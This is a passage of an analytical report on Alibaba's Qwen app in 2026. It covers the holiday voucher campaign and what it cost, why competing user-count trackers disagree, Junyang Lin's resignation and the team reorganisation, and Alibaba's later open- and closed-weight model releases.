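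Caixin Global (2026) reported that users had activated the "Qwen help me" command five billion times, or at least 25 times for every order. That seems high, given that orders took two or three turns. Many attempts may have failed while the system was overloaded, or the count may include requests unrelated to buying.

### Doubao, Yuanbao and Ernie

Three other companies ran campaigns over the same holiday. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao was a partner of the Spring Festival Gala, the state television show that much of China watches on Lunar New Year's Eve. ByteDance also gave away 100,000 gadgets, including robots and drones, and cash prizes of up to 8,888 yuan. Tencent promised 1 billion yuan in cash to users of its chatbot Yuanbao, and Baidu promised 500 million yuan to users of its chatbot Ernie.

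The investment bank Morgan Stanley reviewed the campaigns using QuestMobile's data, as Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026) reported. AICPB published its own estimates, which appear in Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* (2026). The two trackers disagree about almost everything except the winner:

| App | Budget (yuan) | Daily users before and at peak, QuestMobile | Daily users before and at peak, AICPB |
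|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | Over 1.5 billion (Morgan Stanley's estimate) | 84 million, 144.5 million | About 25 million, over 100 million |
| Qwen | 3 billion | 17 million, 73.5 million | Under 10 million, 30 million |
| Yuanbao | 1 billion | 7 million, 40.5 million | 20 million, 50 million |
| Ernie | 500 million | 0.6 million, 0.8 million | Not given |

For Qwen, QuestMobile's higher estimate fits the order numbers better. If customers placed 20 million orders a day and the app never had more than 30 million daily users, there were at least two orders for every three users each day. QuestMobile estimated that 19.7 million of the 73.5 million users on 7 February took part in the campaign, which is a much more plausible share. But this argument relies on Alibaba's own count of orders. For Yuanbao, AICPB's estimate is closer than QuestMobile's to the company's own figure, as it agrees with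 Tencent's statement that the app's peak was above 50 million.

Alibaba seems to have paid more than its rivals for each extra daily user. Dividing each company's budget by the increase in daily users in QuestMobile's figures gives about 53 yuan per added user for Qwen, 30 for Yuanbao and 25 for Doubao. Doubao's actual cost was higher, because Morgan Stanley's figure of 1.5 billion yuan covers only the prizes. Tencent and ByteDance mostly paid people to open an app and enter a draw, while Alibaba paid them to buy things from its own businesses and the shops that sell through them.

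Qwen's new users spent little time in the app. Average daily time per user fell from 6.3 minutes before the campaign to 3 minutes in the week of 16 February, while Doubao's fell from 10.2 to 8.7. The drop suggests that few newcomers used Qwen for anything besides shopping. Short visits aren't necessarily a bad sign for a shopping assistant, since ordering tea should be quick.

### What each order and user cost

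The 3 billion yuan that Alibaba promised equals 25 yuan for each of the 120 million orders in the first six days, which is the value of one voucher. It also equals about 17 yuan ($2.50) for each of the 172 million monthly users the app added between January and February, by AICPB's count.

Both figures are rough upper estimates for the promised money. The 3 billion was for the whole campaign, so spending all of it on the first six days' orders would have left nothing for the rest. Some of it also went to existing users, who could get a voucher by updating the app. Alibaba paid nothing for vouchers that weren't redeemed.

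These figures are upper limits only if Alibaba kept to its budget, and Morgan Stanley thought it had not. The bank multiplied 200 million orders by 25 yuan and concluded that the campaign had probably cost more than 5 billion yuan, including advertising. This assumes that every order used a full voucher, which is unlikely. But if each of the 140 million shoppers used just one full voucher, the vouchers alone cost 3.5 billion yuan.

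The cost per user depends even more on which users are counted. A third firm, Xsignal, estimated that monthly users rose from 72 million in January to 322 million in February, then fell to 170–190 million after the campaign (杜 and 罗, 2026, *AI App半年考*). The app kept about 100 to 120 million of the 250 million users it had added.

| What one divides by | Yuan each, if Alibaba spent 3 billion | Yuan each, if it spent 5 billion |
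|---|---|---|
| 120 million orders, 6 to 11 February | 25 | – |
| 200 million orders, 6 to 23 February | 15 | 25 |
| 172 million added monthly users (AICPB) | 17 | 29 |
| 250 million added monthly users (Xsignal) | 12 | 20 |
| 98 to 118 million added users left after the campaign (Xsignal) | 25 to 31 | 42 to 51 |

Alibaba appears to have spent heavily on the campaign. Its *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* lists "user acquisition of Qwen app" as one of three main reasons its free cash flow fell to an outflow of 17.3 billion yuan. The part of the company that includes the Qwen consumer group lost 21.2 billion yuan before interest, tax and certain other items, up from 9.8 billion in the previous quarter. That part also includes supermarkets, logistics and several other businesses, so the campaign may not have caused most of the increase.

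The orders also did not visibly raise Alibaba's income from rapid delivery, which was 20.8 billion yuan in the quarter before the campaign and 20.0 billion in the campaign quarter. Alibaba deducts some subsidies from that figure, so the volume of goods sold may well have risen.

### Did Qwen3.5 drive the growth?

The timing is the main argument against crediting Qwen3.5 with the app's growth. The app had its busiest day on 7 February, by QuestMobile's estimate, nine days before the flagship model came out. At least 120 million of the roughly 200 million orders came before the release. In the week that began with the release, weekly users fell from 165 million to 127 million.

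According to AICPB, the Qwen app, Doubao and Yuanbao all peaked on 16 February, Lunar New Year's Eve. Qwen's flagship model also came out that day, but its release would hardly explain the peaks of the other two apps.

The app was probably not running on Qwen3.5 when the surge began. Wang's account of the first six days described the app as "Powered by Alibaba’s most advanced Qwen3 foundation model". Alibaba had used almost the same sentence in January, so it may have been a stock phrase that nobody had checked. But the first of these company accounts to name Qwen3.5 instead was the results announcement of 19 March.

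The earlier release of a reasoning version of Qwen3-Max does not explain the app's growth any better. The Asia Society listed that model among China's new models in its preview of the holiday campaigns, but the app still had only about 17 million daily users just before the vouchers appeared.

A more plausible argument for crediting the models is that years of work on them made the app possible. Pandaily's *Alibaba's Qwen App Hits 10 Million Users in One Week* (2025) attributed the app's early success to the "strong technical foundation and open-source influence" of the Qwen series. It cited more than 600 million downloads of the models and praise from the heads of Airbnb and Nvidia. Alibaba similarly describes the app as a way to turn its lead in models into products people use.

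Pandaily's evidence is mostly about developers and companies, many of them outside China, and it doesn't explain why consumers in China would download an app. Qwen models had been popular with developers well before November 2025, but that evidently hadn't been enough to draw many users to the Tongyi app, which ran on them.

The model's quality explains what the app could do better than it explains how many people came to it. Ordering by chat requires a model that can interpret a vague request, ask for missing details and pass the right information to a shop and a payment service. With a much worse model, many of the free orders would have gone wrong, and people who came for the vouchers would have had no reason to use the app again. But the app also depended on services Alibaba had built long before it had language models, especially a payment service that held people's addresses and a delivery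 network with hundreds of thousands of shops.

If people were using the app because it was useful, they should have stayed after the vouchers ended. AICPB found that Qwen had lost the smallest share of its users by 21 February, falling from a peak of 30 million a day to 22 million, and credited its "practical, everyday use cases". Morgan Stanley was more cautious, because people could still spend vouchers until 3 March. Xsignal's later figures partly support both views. The app lost more than 40 per cent of its February users after the campaign, but still had more than twice as many users as in January.

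Alibaba had also hoped people would use the app habitually, but it had less success with this. In September, Qwen's users opened it fewer than 20 times on average, compared with 72 times for Doubao and 66 for DeepSeek's app, according to QuestMobile figures reported by 李 (2026) in *AI入口大战，QuestMobile：豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次、时长第一*.

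## What the figure of 203 million monthly users counts

The outside tracker AICPB estimated that 203 million people used Qwen's mobile app at least once in February 2026. Alibaba claimed more than 300 million for the same month. Both figures cover weeks in which Alibaba was giving away drinks through the app, so they are a better measure of how many people the offer reached than of how many used Qwen regularly. Since then, two of the three main trackers have mostly put the app between 158 and 190 million monthly users, far behind ByteDance's Doubao.

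### AICPB's series

The Qwen app ranked third in the world in February by AICPB's count, behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Doubao. Pan and Chen reported that its monthly users rose from 31.05 million in January to 203 million in February. They linked the jump to the holiday campaigns but did not describe how AICPB makes its estimates. Particle.news' *Alibaba's Qwen Tops Global AI App Growth in November* reports that AICPB ranked the app 24th that month, when it was relaunched, with 18.34 million users. By AICPB's count, the app therefore gained about 13 million users between November and January and about 172 million in February.

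A higher figure, 234 million for May, comes from the same AICPB series, so it does not independently confirm the 203 million. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported the May figure as a rise of more than 13 million in a month, which puts April at roughly 220 million.

QuestMobile's estimate for May was much lower, at 167 million, as TechNode (2026) reported. These are the main counts for the first five months of the year:

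| Month (2026) | Qwen's monthly users | Counted by | What the count covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 31.05 million | AICPB | Mobile app | Pan and Chen |
| January | 72 million | Xsignal | The app, probably with its website | 杜 and 罗 |
| Mid-January | Over 100 million | Alibaba | Consumer users on phones, the web and PCs | Internet Info Agency |
| February | 203 million | AICPB | Mobile app | Pan and Chen |
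| February | 322 million | Xsignal | The app, probably with its website | 杜 and 罗 |
| February | Over 300 million | Alibaba | Consumer users "across all platforms" | Alibaba Cloud |
| May | 167 million | QuestMobile | The app, without plug-ins or assistants built into phones | TechNode |
| May | 234 million | AICPB | Mobile app | Digital Today |

In August, 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026) reported a ranking for the first half of the year that again included QuestMobile's figure of 167 million. The ranking almost certainly repeats the earlier count, because its figures for Doubao and DeepSeek also match those from May.

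Two other reports allow a rough estimate of Qwen's users in March. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Opens Qwen AI to Third-Party Services in Push for Agent Dominance* (2026) gives Doubao 345 million users that month, and Zhu (2026), in *China's AI app market*, puts Doubao at roughly twice the size of the second-largest app. If that second app was Qwen and both reports drew on similar data, Qwen had about 170 million users.

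### Why the counts differ

The Qwen website was too small to explain the gap between AICPB's figure and Alibaba's, even if AICPB counted only the mobile app and Alibaba also counted the website and the PC version. ToolsWithAI's *China AI Products Web Traffic TOP 20* (2026) puts the website's traffic, presumably meaning visits, at 34.88 million in January. Each visitor makes at least one visit, so the site had at most that many visitors. Even if none of them used the mobile app, adding them to AICPB's 31.05 million gives only 66 million, compared with Alibaba's 100 million.

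The same sum for February gives 235 million, at least 65 million short of Alibaba's figure. Probably AICPB counted too few people, Alibaba counted some people more than once, or both, though the PC version may have had tens of millions of users who never used the app or the site. Traffic to the website fell by 9 per cent in February, so the surge was in the app.

Geographic coverage cannot explain much of the difference either. AICPB's ranking covers the world and QuestMobile's covers China, but about 92 per cent of the website's traffic came from China, and the app's shopping features depend on Chinese shops and payment services.

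Alibaba can count the accounts or devices in its own records, while an outside tracker typically observes a sample of phones and scales up the result. QuestMobile put the number of mobile internet users in China at 1.281 billion in September, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). If 16 per cent of the phones in a sample opened Qwen during a month, a tracker would estimate about 205 million users, and an error of one percentage point would change that by 13 million. The sample also has to resemble the population. Nearly half of the orders in the February campaign came from counties and rural areas, so a tracker whose sample overrepresented big cities could have missed many of the new users.

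Company records avoid sampling errors, but they count accounts or devices rather than people. Someone who uses Qwen on a phone and a PC may be counted twice unless Alibaba matches the two. The vouchers and invitation rewards also gave people a reason to open extra accounts. Alibaba Cloud published the 300 million figure without listing the platforms it covered or saying whether Alibaba had removed duplicates.

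The name "Qwen" can mislead because Xsignal's rankings use it for a much smaller Alibaba product and list the main app under its Chinese name, 千问. In August, 杜 and 罗 wrote in a headline that Qwen had fallen below ten million users. They meant the smaller product, which had 8.71 million users in July, compared with 177 million for the main app.

Differences in coverage don't fully explain why the trackers disagree. Of the three, AICPB gave the lowest figure for Doubao in May but the highest for Qwen. It put Doubao at 330 million users, against 382 million from QuestMobile and about 500 million from Xsignal, which includes Doubao's website. If AICPB only used a narrower definition of a user, its figures should be lower for both apps, so the trackers must also differ in whom they observe or how they scale up the results. The disagreement greatly affects how far Qwen appears to trail Doubao,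 which led by 96 million users in AICPB's count and by 215 million in QuestMobile's.

Alibaba's shopping figures offer a rough check on the 203 million. About 140 million people had tried shopping through the app by the end of February, and most of them presumably did so that month, when they could use the vouchers. A monthly total far below 140 million would therefore be hard to believe. AICPB's figure and the higher ones are all consistent with this.

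### Sixfold or threefold growth

The trackers disagree even more about January than about February, so the growth rate depends heavily on which one a reader uses:

| Counted by | January (millions) | February (millions) | Growth | Users added (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICPB | 31.05 | 203 | 6.5 times | 172 |
| Xsignal | 72 | 322 | 4.5 times | 250 |
| Alibaba | Over 100 | Over 300 | About 3 times | About 200 |

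The ratio is approximate because Alibaba gave only minimum figures. If the true numbers were 120 million and 310 million, for example, the ratio would be about 2.6.

AICPB's January figure looks too low. Xsignal counted 40 million monthly users within 30 days of the November launch, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba's Qwen app hits 40 million users* (2025), and its January count was 72 million. If AICPB missed much of that earlier growth, its series overstates February's growth. An increase of between three and four and a half times is probably more accurate than sixfold. In all three counts, the app added well over 100 million users in a single month.

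Mixing Alibaba's figures with AICPB's gives very different estimates of growth. The app appears to have grown almost tenfold if AICPB's January figure is compared with Alibaba's February one, but only to have doubled if Alibaba's January figure is compared with AICPB's February one. Readers of press reports could easily have made the second comparison, because Asia Society gave Alibaba's figure of more than 100 million in its preview of the holiday and Reuters published AICPB's 203 million a month later.

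### How often people used the app

The DAU/MAU ratio, which divides the average number of daily users by the number of monthly users, is one way to tell one-time visitors from regular users. If 100 people use an app during a 30-day month, it has 100 monthly users whether each person opens it on one day or every day. The ratio is about 3 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

The ratio also gives the average number of days on which each user opened the app:

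average days of use = days in the month × average daily users ÷ monthly users

AICPB's figures put an upper limit on the number of days the average user opened the app in February. Even if the app had matched its peak of 30 million daily users every day, the average monthly user would have opened it on about four days (28 × 30 ÷ 203). On 21 February it had 22 million users, 11 per cent of the monthly total. If every day had been at that level, the average would have been about three days.

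QuestMobile's much higher daily peak of 73.5 million users is 36 per cent of AICPB's 203 million monthly users, but this ratio means little. It reflects the difference between the two firms' estimates as much as people's use of the app, and it uses the busiest day instead of an average one.

Retention is a better measure of whether the newcomers stayed. It is the share of people who start using an app in one period and still use it later, for example 30 days after their first visit. Calculating it requires following the same people over time. Neither Alibaba nor the trackers appear to have published a retention figure for the February newcomers, or a monthly DAU/MAU ratio for March to May.

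Xsignal's monthly counts set an upper limit on the share of February's users who kept using the app. 杜 and 罗 reported that after the campaign, the app had no more than 190 million monthly users until June. Even if all of them had also used it in February, they would make up only 59 per cent of that month's 322 million. The true share was probably lower, since some of the later users must have been new. The limit applies to everyone who used the app in February, including people who had used it before the vouchers. Those who started using it during the campaign may well have left at a higher rate.

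AICPB's figures set no such limit on how many people left, because its monthly count rose after February and new users could have replaced any number of them. Daily use did fall after the holiday, according to Ruwitch (2026), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR in late March.

Many Qwen users also used another assistant. QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of all AI apps in May, excluding plug-ins and phone makers' built-in assistants. Doubao's 382 million and Qwen's 167 million add up to 549 million. If the 499 million counts each person once, at least 50 million people, or about 30 per cent of Qwen's users, used both apps that month.

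The best evidence about habits is QuestMobile's count of uses per person in September. Qwen averaged fewer than 20, far below Doubao and DeepSeek and also below Yuanbao (38.7) and Moonshot AI's Kimi (26.2), according to 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026). Multiplying each app's average by its number of users gives a rough total. Qwen's 158 million users opened it at most 3.2 billion times that month. Doubao had fewer than three times as many users (419 million), but they opened it about 30 billion times, more than nine times Qwen's total. DeepSeek had fewer users than Qwen (123 million), but they opened it about 8 billion times.

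Qwen had more monthly users than DeepSeek but was clearly behind it in frequency of use. Comparing frequency is a little unfair to Qwen, which Alibaba built partly for shopping. Someone who orders lunch through Qwen twice a week has formed a habit but would record fewer uses than someone who asks Doubao several questions a day. QuestMobile's averages don't separate orders from questions, so they can't show how many such shoppers Qwen had.

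### Qwen and Doubao after February

The three trackers give these figures for the months since the campaign:

| Month (2026) | Counted by | Qwen (millions) | Doubao (millions) | Doubao's users per Qwen user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | AICPB | 234 | 330 | 1.4 |
| May | QuestMobile | 167 | 382 | 2.3 |
| June | Xsignal | About 207 | 528 | 2.6 |
| July | Xsignal | 177 | 529 | 3.0 |
| September | Probably QuestMobile | 158 | 419 | 2.7 |

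The June figure for Qwen is calculated from Xsignal's report that the app lost 14.55 per cent of its users in July. The September figure comes from DoNews, which did not name its source, but its number for Doubao matches QuestMobile's for that month.

Qwen seemed to be catching up with Doubao in the spring. In May, after ByteDance announced paid subscriptions, AICPB recorded its first decline for Doubao, of about 6 million users. Washinmura's *China's AI App 'Doubao' Loses 6 Million Users After Announcing Paid Version* (2026) reported that AICPB's founder, Li Bangzhu, called this a worrying signal for ByteDance. Later figures from the other trackers don't support his concern. QuestMobile's count for Doubao rose by 37 million between May and September, while its count for Qwen fell by 9 million. In Xsignal's July ranking, Quark, another Alibaba assistant, passed Qwen with 192 million users.

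Whether Qwen kept its February level depends on the tracker. AICPB's figures show that it did at least until May, when the app had 15 per cent more users than in February. The app had lost 45 per cent of its February users by July, according to Xsignal.

Xsignal is probably right that Qwen's monthly users fell after February. AICPB seems to have missed much of the February surge, since its daily peak is hard to reconcile with the number of orders Alibaba reported. If its monthly figure for February was also too low, its later rise to 234 million could hide a real decline. For May, QuestMobile gives Qwen 167 million monthly users and Xsignal gives it between 170 and 190 million, even though their figures for Doubao differ by more than 100 million. The most likely level for the spring is therefore about 170 or 180 million, well below Alibaba's and Xsignal's February figures but above every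 count for January.

QuestMobile now also publishes a separate count for Qwen Office, a work assistant that Alibaba built from three older products in August. It had 46.7 million monthly users across all devices in October, the most of any AI office product, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). 杜, 罗 and 任's *AI应用月报* (2026) gives Xsignal's August count as only 1.2 million. Some of the difference may be growth, but a 38-fold rise in two months is unlikely, so QuestMobile probably included kinds of access that Xsignal left out. Adding the 46.7 million to the app's 158 million could count the same person twice.

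## Lin's resignation and what became of Qwen afterwards

Junyang Lin resigned on 3 March 2026, while Alibaba was planning to break up the team he led. That plan is the best-supported explanation for his decision, but he gave no public reason at the time, and the reports linking the two rely on unnamed sources. Some developers feared that Alibaba would stop releasing open models after he left. It released two more in April and a far larger one in August, but it attached new conditions to the August model and has kept its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed.

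### The resignation and the other departures

Lin handed in his resignation on the afternoon of 3 March, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, translated in Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026). KrASIA, which adapts articles by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, gives the same date. At 00:11 Beijing time on 4 March, Lin wrote on X: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." He did not say whether he was leaving Alibaba altogether.

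Tongyi Lab held an emergency meeting at about 1 p.m., and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, came to address the staff. About an hour later, Lin told his colleagues on WeChat to keep working as planned, but didn't say whether he would return. Willison thought Alibaba might still retain some of the people who were leaving. But Pan and Chen reported that Alibaba confirmed Lin's departure in a letter to staff on 5 March, and Caixin gives 7 March as his last day.

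Pan and Chen counted Lin as the third senior Qwen executive to leave that year, after Hui Binyuan, who led work on coding models, and Yu Bowen. Yu led post-training, the later stages of training in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason.

LatePost reported that Hui had left for Meta in January and that Lin had since taken over his coding team. Caixin Global's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) also dates Hui's exit to January. Some reports wrongly suggest that he followed Lin out. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* names him among the people who did, and he posted "bye qwen, me too" after Lin's announcement, according to *Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026).

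The date of Yu's departure is less certain. Caixin Global gives 4 March, while *Qwen AI Head Quits* (Zhang, 2026) gives 2 March. The date matters because Lin could have been reacting to Yu's departure only if Yu left first. More outlets give 4 March, but some may be repeating LatePost. LatePost was already able to name Yu's successor that day, so Yu probably did not leave on impulse.

Li Kaixin, who had worked on Qwen3.5 and on Qwen's vision and coding models, posted a farewell after Lin's announcement. Several younger researchers reportedly resigned the same day, according to KrASIA, which gives no number. The core team had just over 100 people, so even a few departures could matter.

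### Why Lin left

Press reports offered four main explanations. Alibaba's executives acknowledged parts of three of them at the meeting on 4 March, according to 36Kr's account:

| Explanation | What Alibaba's executives acknowledged | What unnamed sources added |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation | The company was changing the team's structure and had explained this badly | The lab would divide Qwen by function, which reduced Lin's role |
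| A new researcher from Google | New people would change the make-up of the team | Zhou Hao would run post-training |
| Shortage of resources | The team had tight limits on computing power and hiring | The limits had slowed work on the models |
| Commercial pressure | Nothing specific | People inside Alibaba questioned whether open models cost it revenue |

Lin confirmed none of them. The Standard's *Alibabas Qwen AI division head becomes latest exec to leave this year* reports that he, Yu and Hui did not respond to requests for comment. The posts by Lin that the press quoted give no reason.

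The reorganisation is the best-supported explanation for Lin's resignation because it directly affected his job and conflicted with his views. The Qwen team worked on text, images and code, and had its own people for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), post-training and computing infrastructure. Tongyi Lab planned to separate these groups and merge them with its other teams, including Wan, which makes image and video models, and Bailing, which makes speech models. According to LatePost, Lin had argued for a year that people working on different stages of training should be more closely integrated.

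Alibaba had a reasonable case for the change. The Qwen team was building image, speech and robotics models while other teams in the same lab worked on similar ones. It had also set up its own infrastructure team in mid-2025, although another part of Alibaba Cloud already did that work. ByteDance organised its main Doubao models by training stage, much as Alibaba now planned to do.

There were also arguments for Lin's position. The team had trained Qwen3.5 on text and images together from the start, which is probably easier when the same group handles both. Lin had also tried to resolve at least one of the overlaps himself. The Qwen team had proposed merging with Wan and built its own image model only after that failed. LatePost also noted that companies usually reorganise such teams after a clear setback, whereas Qwen's reputation and morale were fairly good.

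The best-known version of the explanation involving Google is weaker. Willison wrote that the trigger seemed to be a reorganisation that put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but said he had not confirmed this. The researcher, Zhou Hao, had worked on reinforcement learning for Gemini 3.0. LatePost reported that he would take over Yu's job running post-training, not Lin's job, and KrASIA wrote that his formal role was still under discussion. If he did take over post-training, he would report directly to Zhou Jingren, the head of the lab, instead of Lin, which would make his arrival part of the reorganisation rather than a separate explanation.

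Qwen was short of resources, but no report shows that this made Lin leave. Employees asked at the meeting why start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud when Alibaba's own researchers could not get enough. Zhou Jingren acknowledged the limits and attributed the difference to historical factors. ByteDance's equivalent team reportedly had close to 2,000 people. The complaint about computing power may still have mattered to Lin, since Caixin reports that he wanted more independence for Qwen's infrastructure.

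Commercial pressure is the hardest to assess. Free models can reduce sales of Alibaba's paid service, but KrASIA reported that some organisations that adopted them later bought Alibaba Cloud services. According to LatePost, people inside Alibaba had questioned whether the strategy was worthwhile. KrASIA also reported that some employees thought Alibaba's AI strategy was diverging from the model team's priorities, but noted that Alibaba had not confirmed this. None of this shows that anybody asked Lin to stop releasing open models.

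There were also rumours that Lin had been forced out. Chen Cheng, a Qwen contributor, believed that leaving was not Lin's choice, according to Taibo's *Suddenly! Lin Junyang, the leader of Alibaba's Qianwen Big Model* (2026), but 36Kr confirmed that Lin had submitted his own resignation. Perhaps the most plausible reading is that he resigned because Alibaba was taking away much of his job, which would fit both accounts.

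### What the launches and the app can explain

Lin resigned the day after the Small models came out, while Elon Musk's praise was circulating, and Reuters published the figure of 203 million users along with the news of his departure. The timing fits several incompatible explanations. He could have stayed to finish Qwen3.5 and then left, or the dispute over his team could have come to a head in a week that happened to include a launch. The team released Qwen3.5 models on 16 February, 24 February and 2 March, so a resignation on any day from 16 February to 10 March would have come within eight days of a release.

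Some of the changes also began before Qwen3.5. Hui left in January, and Zhou Hao joined Alibaba the same month. Lin was still posting recruitment messages in late February, which suggests that he had only recently started planning to leave, though managers often keep recruiting until they leave.

LatePost reported that some executives called Qwen3.5 "half-finished", which is the most specific link between the launches and the dispute. If true, this would mean that the model's good reception outside Alibaba did not protect Lin within the company. LatePost did not name the executives, quote their reasons or say that they had any part in the reorganisation.

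LatePost also mentioned the app as a source of tension, because the holiday campaign had not brought it much closer to Doubao. According to QuestMobile, Doubao had 67 million more daily users than Qwen before the campaign and 71 million more when each app was at its peak. But Lin did not run the app, and most of its February growth came from vouchers, so neither the growth nor the remaining gap is good evidence of why he left.

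### How Alibaba responded

At the meeting, Alibaba's executives described the reorganisation as an expansion and denied that internal politics had played a part. Jiang Fang, the chief people officer, said the changes were meant to bring in more people and resources. Lin's role could still have been shrinking, as reported, if he was to have a smaller part of a larger operation.

In the letter of 5 March, Eddie Wu announced that he, Zhou Jingren and the group's chief technology officer, Wu Zeming, would form a task force to direct resources from across Alibaba to the models. Business Chief's *Inside Alibaba’s CEO-Led AI Task Force Initiative* presents this as a long-term strategic shift rather than an emergency reaction to the departures. That is only partly convincing, because the same letter confirmed Lin's exit and came a day after employees had complained about a lack of computing power.

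China Daily reported that Eddie Wu also promised to keep Alibaba's open-source strategy and spend more on research. Alibaba could continue that strategy without opening its best models, because it already released many models openly while keeping Qwen3-Max closed.

Later in March, Alibaba combined Tongyi Lab, the Qwen app and its other main AI businesses in a new unit, Alibaba Token Hub. This put the models and the app, which had belonged to different parts of the company, under the same head, Eddie Wu. The unit also included Wukong, an AI platform for businesses, and the service that sells access to Alibaba's models. Fu called that service a "central pillar".

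### Open and closed models since March

Alibaba has released both open and closed models since Lin left:

| Date (2026) | Model | Weights | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| May | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | – |
| 12 August | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Open | Alibaba's own, with revenue thresholds |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | Open | Apache 2.0 |
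| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Closed | – |

Alibaba released two more open models in April, after Lin had left, according to Qwen's release log. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* lists the larger one under Apache 2.0. But that model has less than a tenth as many parameters as the February flagship, and Alibaba did not release an open successor of the flagship's size.

The fear seemed more justified in May, when Alibaba Cloud launched Qwen3.7-Max, a model for long tasks, without open weights. The log, which leaves out some specialised models, lists no open model from that generation and has no entries for the 16 weeks between 22 April and 12 August. But it also has a gap of more than 22 weeks before Qwen3.5, when Lin was in charge. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* also notes that Alibaba had already been keeping its top-tier models closed since late 2025.

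In August, Alibaba went further in releasing model weights than it had under Lin. Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and promised to release its weights the following week. According to Qwen's model card, it was the first Max-class model the team had opened. The open-weight version handles only text and always reasons before it answers, while the hosted version also processes images and has built-in tools. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would occupy about 4,800 gigabytes, roughly six times as much as those of the February flagship.

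The licence is also stricter than Apache 2.0. A company that sells access to the model, or an AI work assistant built on it, needs a separate licence if its revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026). Companies can use the model internally without one. Anyone with at least 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

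These conditions address the worry LatePost reported in March, that open models could cost Alibaba revenue from its paid service. A hospital that runs the model on its own machines is unaffected, but a large cloud company that wants to sell it in competition with Alibaba has to negotiate. The weights are still open, but users have less freedom than with Qwen3.5.

Two days later, the team released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. The new model has about a fifteenth of the February flagship's parameters, but according to Qwen's model card, it scored between 0.8 and 6.7 points higher on GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, IFBench and LiveCodeBench. The team may have changed some test settings between the two sets of tests, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

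Alibaba again kept the weights closed when it released Qwen4-Max in November. It previewed the model on the 11th and made it generally available on the 16th, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. The contrast holds for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, which had open weights, but not for Qwen3-Max or Qwen3.7-Max, which were also closed. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports that Alibaba plans to open the small and medium Qwen4 models. Alibaba does not appear to have released any of them by early December.

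### Whether Lin's departure made a difference

An investor told 36Kr in March that Qwen could fall behind by six months to a year if the whole group left. The later releases don't show an obvious delay. Qwen's model card compares Qwen3.8-Max with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 31 tests. Qwen3.8-Max came first outright on six, although some of the rivals' scores are missing. In February, the Qwen3.5 flagship had come first on five of 40 tests against the closed models Alibaba chose for comparison then. But the investor was describing a mass departure, and most of the team may have stayed.

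The April models are particularly poor evidence of how Qwen managed without Lin. They came out only six or seven weeks after he left, so the team had probably done much of the work while he was there. Later models also build on work from his time there. Both Qwen3.8 model cards describe the same mix of Gated DeltaNet and full-attention layers as Qwen3.5, and the 2.4-trillion-parameter model has the same number of experts per layer as the February flagship.

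Alibaba's choices about openness may have had causes other than Lin's departure. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a larger open model, a few days before Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July and promised to open it. Competition might have led Alibaba to make that promise even if Lin had stayed. In April, AI Central linked Alibaba's closed releases to the company's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, a goal that would also have put pressure on Lin.

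Zhou Jingren, whom insiders credited with the open-source strategy, stayed at Alibaba. The later open releases are consistent with the strategy being Zhou's, but also with Lin having been its main advocate and Alibaba continuing a policy that attracted developers. Yu's departure and the reorganisation happened at about the same time as Lin's exit, so it is impossible to separate their effects on the models from the effects of Lin leaving.

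### Pragmatik Labs

Lin announced his own company, Pragmatik Labs, on 12 August, the same day the Qwen team released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. The company is based in Shanghai and researches agents that can act in both the digital and physical worlds, according to The Standard's *Former Alibaba Qwen AI model leader founds new AI company* (2026). The venture capital firms HongShan and Gaorong Ventures led the funding round, and Alibaba's rival Tencent also invested. Lin sought a $2 billion valuation for the company, according to Osawa's *Former Alibaba Star Researcher Starts New AI Lab, Seeks $2 Billion Valuation*.

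The new work continues an interest he had at Alibaba, where he set up a robotics team in 2025. LatePost reported that several investors and large companies had approached him before he resigned, some hoping he would start a company. He therefore had good alternatives to accepting a smaller role, but LatePost did not report that any particular offer led him to resign.
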